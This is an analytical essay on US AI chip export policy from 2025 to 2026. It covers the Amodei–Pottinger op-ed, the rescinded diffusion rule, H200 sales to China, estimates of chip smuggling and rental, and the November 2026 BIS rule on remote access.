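The argument that the chips have harmless uses is strongest for clouds that American companies run themselves. A chip that screens bank transfers one month can help to train a model the next, and a local reseller has less reason than Oracle to check who is using it. The op-ed's conditions would address this risk, and Oracle came close to accepting their aim. In February Glueck wrote that American industry "does not oppose greater export controls in this space" and that Washington should use every lever to keep its chips from the Chinese Communist Party.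 He wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with public consultation. He therefore disagreed with Amodei and Pottinger mostly about means, while Huang, once he was arguing for sales to China itself, also disagreed with them about the end.

### Is it a race at all?

Some critics reject the idea that the United States must reach powerful AI before China does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the chip strategy to three beliefs that spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared: human-level AI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. The op-ed relies on versions of the first and third beliefs.

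Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, attacked these beliefs in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to Anthropic's May 2026 paper. He thought a point from his earlier rebuttal of Amodei's DeepSeek essay still applied, joking that powerful AI is "always two years away from being two years away." Amodei had given a date of 2026 or 2027 for powerful AI, and Anthropic's later paper gave 2028.

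The argument behind the joke is about adoption, and it has aged better than the joke. Ding found that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, mostly through routine uses like communication and logistics. China is slow to spread such technologies through its economy. It has strong cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. So even if China's AI models equaled America's, they would not give it the "commanding lead" that Amodei feared. And if AI's effect on national power is ten or more years away, the op-ed's case for urgency fails, while controls may push chip supply chains out of America's reach.

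This is the best objection to the op-ed, since it grants that AI may improve as fast as Amodei expects and still denies that the next few years decide everything. It is weakest on software, because an AI that finds security holes can matter without new factories or a retrained army, as the Firefox fixes made with Claude Mythos Preview showed. Ding replies that such tools may help defenders as much as attackers. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI engineers built a product entirely from AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning it up. He says little about the possibility that AI will learn to do that cleanup too, which would make history a poorer guide.

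Two weeks after the op-ed, Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, argued against its way of thinking in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). The article may be a reply to the op-ed itself, though it doesn't mention the op-ed, Amodei or Pottinger. Graylin and Triolo write that Anthropic and OpenAI promoted "beating China" in what looked like an attempt to align with the incoming administration.

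Graylin and Triolo argued that the greater danger comes from extremists and criminals, who would use AI with less hesitation than a state that fears retaliation. They therefore wanted the American and Chinese governments to set common standards, do joint research and ease trade restrictions on civilian AI. They warned that treating AI as a contest one side must win could bring on the conflict it is meant to prepare for, especially over Taiwan and its chip factories. They also wrote that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared", but even estimates from late 2026 put it at several months.

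That error doesn't undermine their case for cooperation. Anthropic, too, now wants to work with China on safety. The disagreement is over whether China will cooperate while the United States withholds chips, and Ding is right that Anthropic should have counted the likely damage to cooperation as a drawback in its paper. He also doubts Anthropic's assumption that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites theoretical work on AI races suggesting that adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how capable they are.

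Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the lasting advantage will go to the country whose models, cloud services and developer tools the world adopts, and that a few months' lead on a benchmark is worth little. This view gives Nvidia's argument about market share a reasonable basis, but it assumes, as Ding does, that an early lead will not help a country pull further ahead.

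### Nvidia against Anthropic

The companies' dispute became public in spring 2025, when BIS was taking comments on the diffusion rule. Anthropic filed its submission on April 29 and summarized it the next day in Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It backed the rule, opposed any pause and asked for three changes:

- Middle-group countries with good data-center security should be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington.
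- BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s that a company could buy without a license, because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones.
- BIS should have more money for enforcement.

Anthropic now went well beyond the op-ed in one respect, by defending the caps on foreign compute, partly as a way to make sure that companies built their data centers in America.

Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these claims "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and said America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to CNBC's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling ‘tall tales’* (2025). Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any one company's interest.

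Both stories came from press reports, which Anthropic cited. But the woman with the false pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors made for ordinary PCs, in 2022, so her case had nothing to do with AI chips. Another of Anthropic's examples, a South Korean operation that sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, is no better. Those chips averaged about $226 each, while an H100 cost about $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures. A Singapore case over servers worth $390 million, with Nvidia chips allegedly bound for DeepSeek, was far more relevant, but Nvidia's retort did not address it. It has also become harder for Nvidia to keep mocking smuggling stories. On December 3, 2026, senators of both parties questioned Huang about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony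 Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang's best-known remark about Amodei, that he disagreed with "almost everything" he says, answered a question about jobs rather than chips. A reporter in Paris had asked him in June 2025 about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025). Huang added that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei called a similar charge an "outrageous lie" on a podcast in July, and that Nvidia responded by accusing him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". The dispute returned to chips in 2026, when Patel asked Huang about Amodei's comparison of chip sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons,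 and Huang called the comparison "lunacy".

Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic would each profit from the policy they recommend. Dangor reported that in January 2025 Nvidia earned 17 percent of its revenue in China and more abroad than at home. Oracle sells cloud services around the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and buys scarce chips, and it complained in its submission that supply was holding American labs back. Fewer foreign buyers would leave more chips for Anthropic. Huang made this accusation when he asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose a market to benefit another.

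These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, many of which are checkable. Huawei's production, for example, is the same whoever counts it. Self-interest also doesn't explain every position. Anthropic risked annoying a supplier it relied on, and Oracle supported tighter controls on China. Financial accounts cannot settle the harder disagreement over how soon AI will change the balance of power and how quickly China could replace American chips.

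## What became of the diffusion rule, and the op-ed's part in it

The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule on May 13, 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have burdened companies and "stifled American innovation", and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officers not to enforce the rule.

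Neither complaint was an argument for letting Chinese firms use American chips. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, on protecting supply chains against diversion, and on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. But guidance only explains how the bureau reads existing law, without adding any license requirement.

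The diffusion rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for eighteen months, because a press release doesn't remove a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts restated older guidance. BIS had promised a replacement without giving a date.

The administration meanwhile promoted chip sales abroad. Smith and Burack (2025) recount in *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* that Trump, on a trip to the Gulf that May, announced sales worth tens of billions of dollars to partners including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The diffusion rule would have capped chip sales to both countries. By October, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing the new priority as exporting the whole "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and models.

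### Sales to China itself

In April 2025 Commerce began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it lifted the restriction. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). China then restricted H20 imports itself, which limited the effect of the reversal.

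In December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into regulation. BIS would no longer presume that it would deny licenses for China and Macau if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It would judge each application individually. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, qualifies, but Nvidia's GB200, at about 40,000, does not. BIS attached several conditions:

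- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples in the United States before the chips left.
- The buyer had to screen its remote users, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of those with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

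The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that these terms could allow exports of up to one million chips, twenty times the 50,000 H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-group country such as India over three years. Actual sales were far smaller. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

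BIS still presumed that it would deny chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. So a Shanghai company could apply for H200s to use at home with some hope of success, but not for its own data center in Singapore. But it could rent Nvidia's newer and better Blackwell chips in Singapore without a license if someone else owned them.

### How many restricted chips was China using?

Smuggled chips and rented chips need separate counts, since renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026.

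Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It collected allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases. It also estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. It combined the results to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

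The range is wide because the known cases are few and large. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. Its median guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, was about a quarter.

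On November 12, 2026, Dylan Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They used a commercial model that tracks chips from production to destination. The firm had long found that more chips left the supply chain than data centers outside China appeared to have installed, and it attributes the difference to smuggling.

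Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) set out some of the public evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships it, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category includes ordinary servers, which China may legally buy, so the SemiAnalysis analysts also looked at prices. Units in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which they say only AI servers cost. They estimate the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

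The prices are better evidence than the ratio of 75, which would be high for any product that passes through a third country. Some of the mismatch may also come from licensed H200s, since the January rule sends them through the United States for testing. The $11 billion is also too little to account for 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about $35 billion of servers, or two million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimate therefore relies on private data that outsiders cannot check. It is higher than the top of Epoch AI's range, but it also covers most of another year.

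The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to establish the facts about even one buyer. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. By November 2026 the Justice Department had taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department. In September, C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced other routes for chips into China, including purchases by universities.

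Megaspeed reportedly rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and those reports do not depend on the missing 50,000. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that such rentals were usually lawful because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. SemiAnalysis (2025) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies, and that developers were building about three gigawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia alone. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together now provide almost half of China's AI compute.

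This supports the op-ed's claim that foreign data centers were a serious gap in the controls, although renters did not need the shell companies it mentioned.

Dylan Patel and his colleagues take smuggling seriously but don't want to stop the renting. They argued that renting sends profits to American companies, lets Washington see what Chinese labs are doing, and lets it cut them off almost at once. It also makes China slightly less keen to use its own chips. These are real advantages over selling the chips outright, but the power to cut off access is less useful than it sounds because a lab keeps any model it has already trained.

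### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

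The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to renting by a Chinese customer anywhere in the world outside the United States. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. In H100s:

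12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

For the newer GB200, the threshold is about 300 chips.

A Norwegian operator that owns 2,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Beijing company without a license, because they total about 11 million TPP. Renting the same customer another 100 would bring the total above 12 million and require a license, even though the chips never left Norway. The operator would still need one if it divided the 800 between two sites that work together as one system, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". An operator could stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected sites. Those would be somewhat useful for running models, but much less so for training a large one, which needs chips that exchange data constantly.

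The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the diffusion rule's limits on rented chips began. BIS also no longer considers the size of the model the customer is training. It exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

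BIS will consider license applications above the threshold case by case, so the effect on Chinese developers depends on decisions it has yet to make. Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of the bureau's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

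To curb smuggling, a separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing under US export controls. BIS also tightened the checks that chip manufacturers abroad must make when a designer from a restricted country orders advanced chips.

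The same document formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the controls on model weights, and restores the older requirements for China, the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS keeps one less visible part of the rule, its worldwide authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro could not deliver orders already placed there, and that banks had paused data center loans. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

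### The op-ed's proposals and the two rules

| Op-ed proposal | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | BIS rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable security standards for data centers in countries China might use | Detailed standards and yearly audits for validated end users | Checks on who owns the customers; no general security standard |
| A promise not to help China's AI efforts | Limits on renting chips to train models above 10^26 operations | License to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP |
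| Tracking of AI hardware exports | Chip inventories twice a year from validated end users | Reports on chips for American companies in five countries |
| Largest data centers in the US and its closest partners | Country caps and the 50/25/7 limits | No limit on location |

The November rule most resembles the op-ed in its limits on Chinese use of foreign data centers, which go further than the diffusion rule's. It turns much of the promise Amodei and Pottinger wanted into a license requirement for both training and running models, though BIS can still approve a large rental.

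The diffusion rule was closer to the op-ed's other proposals. Its security conditions were the kind of "verifiable" standards the op-ed asked for, and its percentage limits kept at least half of an American cloud company's chips in the United States. The November rule instead favors American ownership, so an American company can put as many chips in Malaysia as it likes, as long as the exporter files the reports and the company does not rent too many to Chinese customers.

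### Did the op-ed influence policy?

The op-ed could have had little influence on the design of the diffusion rule, because drafts were circulating weeks before the article appeared. If Amodei and Pottinger hoped to persuade the incoming administration to keep that approach, they failed, since the administration abandoned the rule within four months.

There is little public evidence that officials or legislators later relied on the op-ed. The clearest citation is in a June 2025 commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, in which Smith and Burack urged Trump to adopt a better diffusion rule. They quoted the op-ed's opening claims about the strategic importance of AI and used its line about shell companies and foreign data centers. They credited the claims to Pottinger, as Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and did not mention Amodei. So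 the op-ed reached people whom a Republican administration might listen to, and Pottinger's name probably helped, but the commentary doesn't show that anyone in government acted on it.

Neither the May 2025 announcement nor the November 2026 press release mentions the op-ed, though such documents seldom cite newspaper articles. Public comments and hearing records may mention it.

Anthropic and Pottinger also argued for export controls before Congress, but the administration loosened them. Trump approved H200 sales to China in the same month that Anthropic's Chhabra testified against them. On January 14, 2026, Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China's lack of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. BIS's rule on H200 sales was due to appear in the Federal Register the next day.

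The November rule has more likely sources than the op-ed, though it resembles part of what the op-ed proposed. Inquiries into Megaspeed and Super Micro had drawn attention to data centers in Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that observers expected Congress to examine the administration's record closely. According to Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. It had also passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud services in 2024, before the op-ed appeared.
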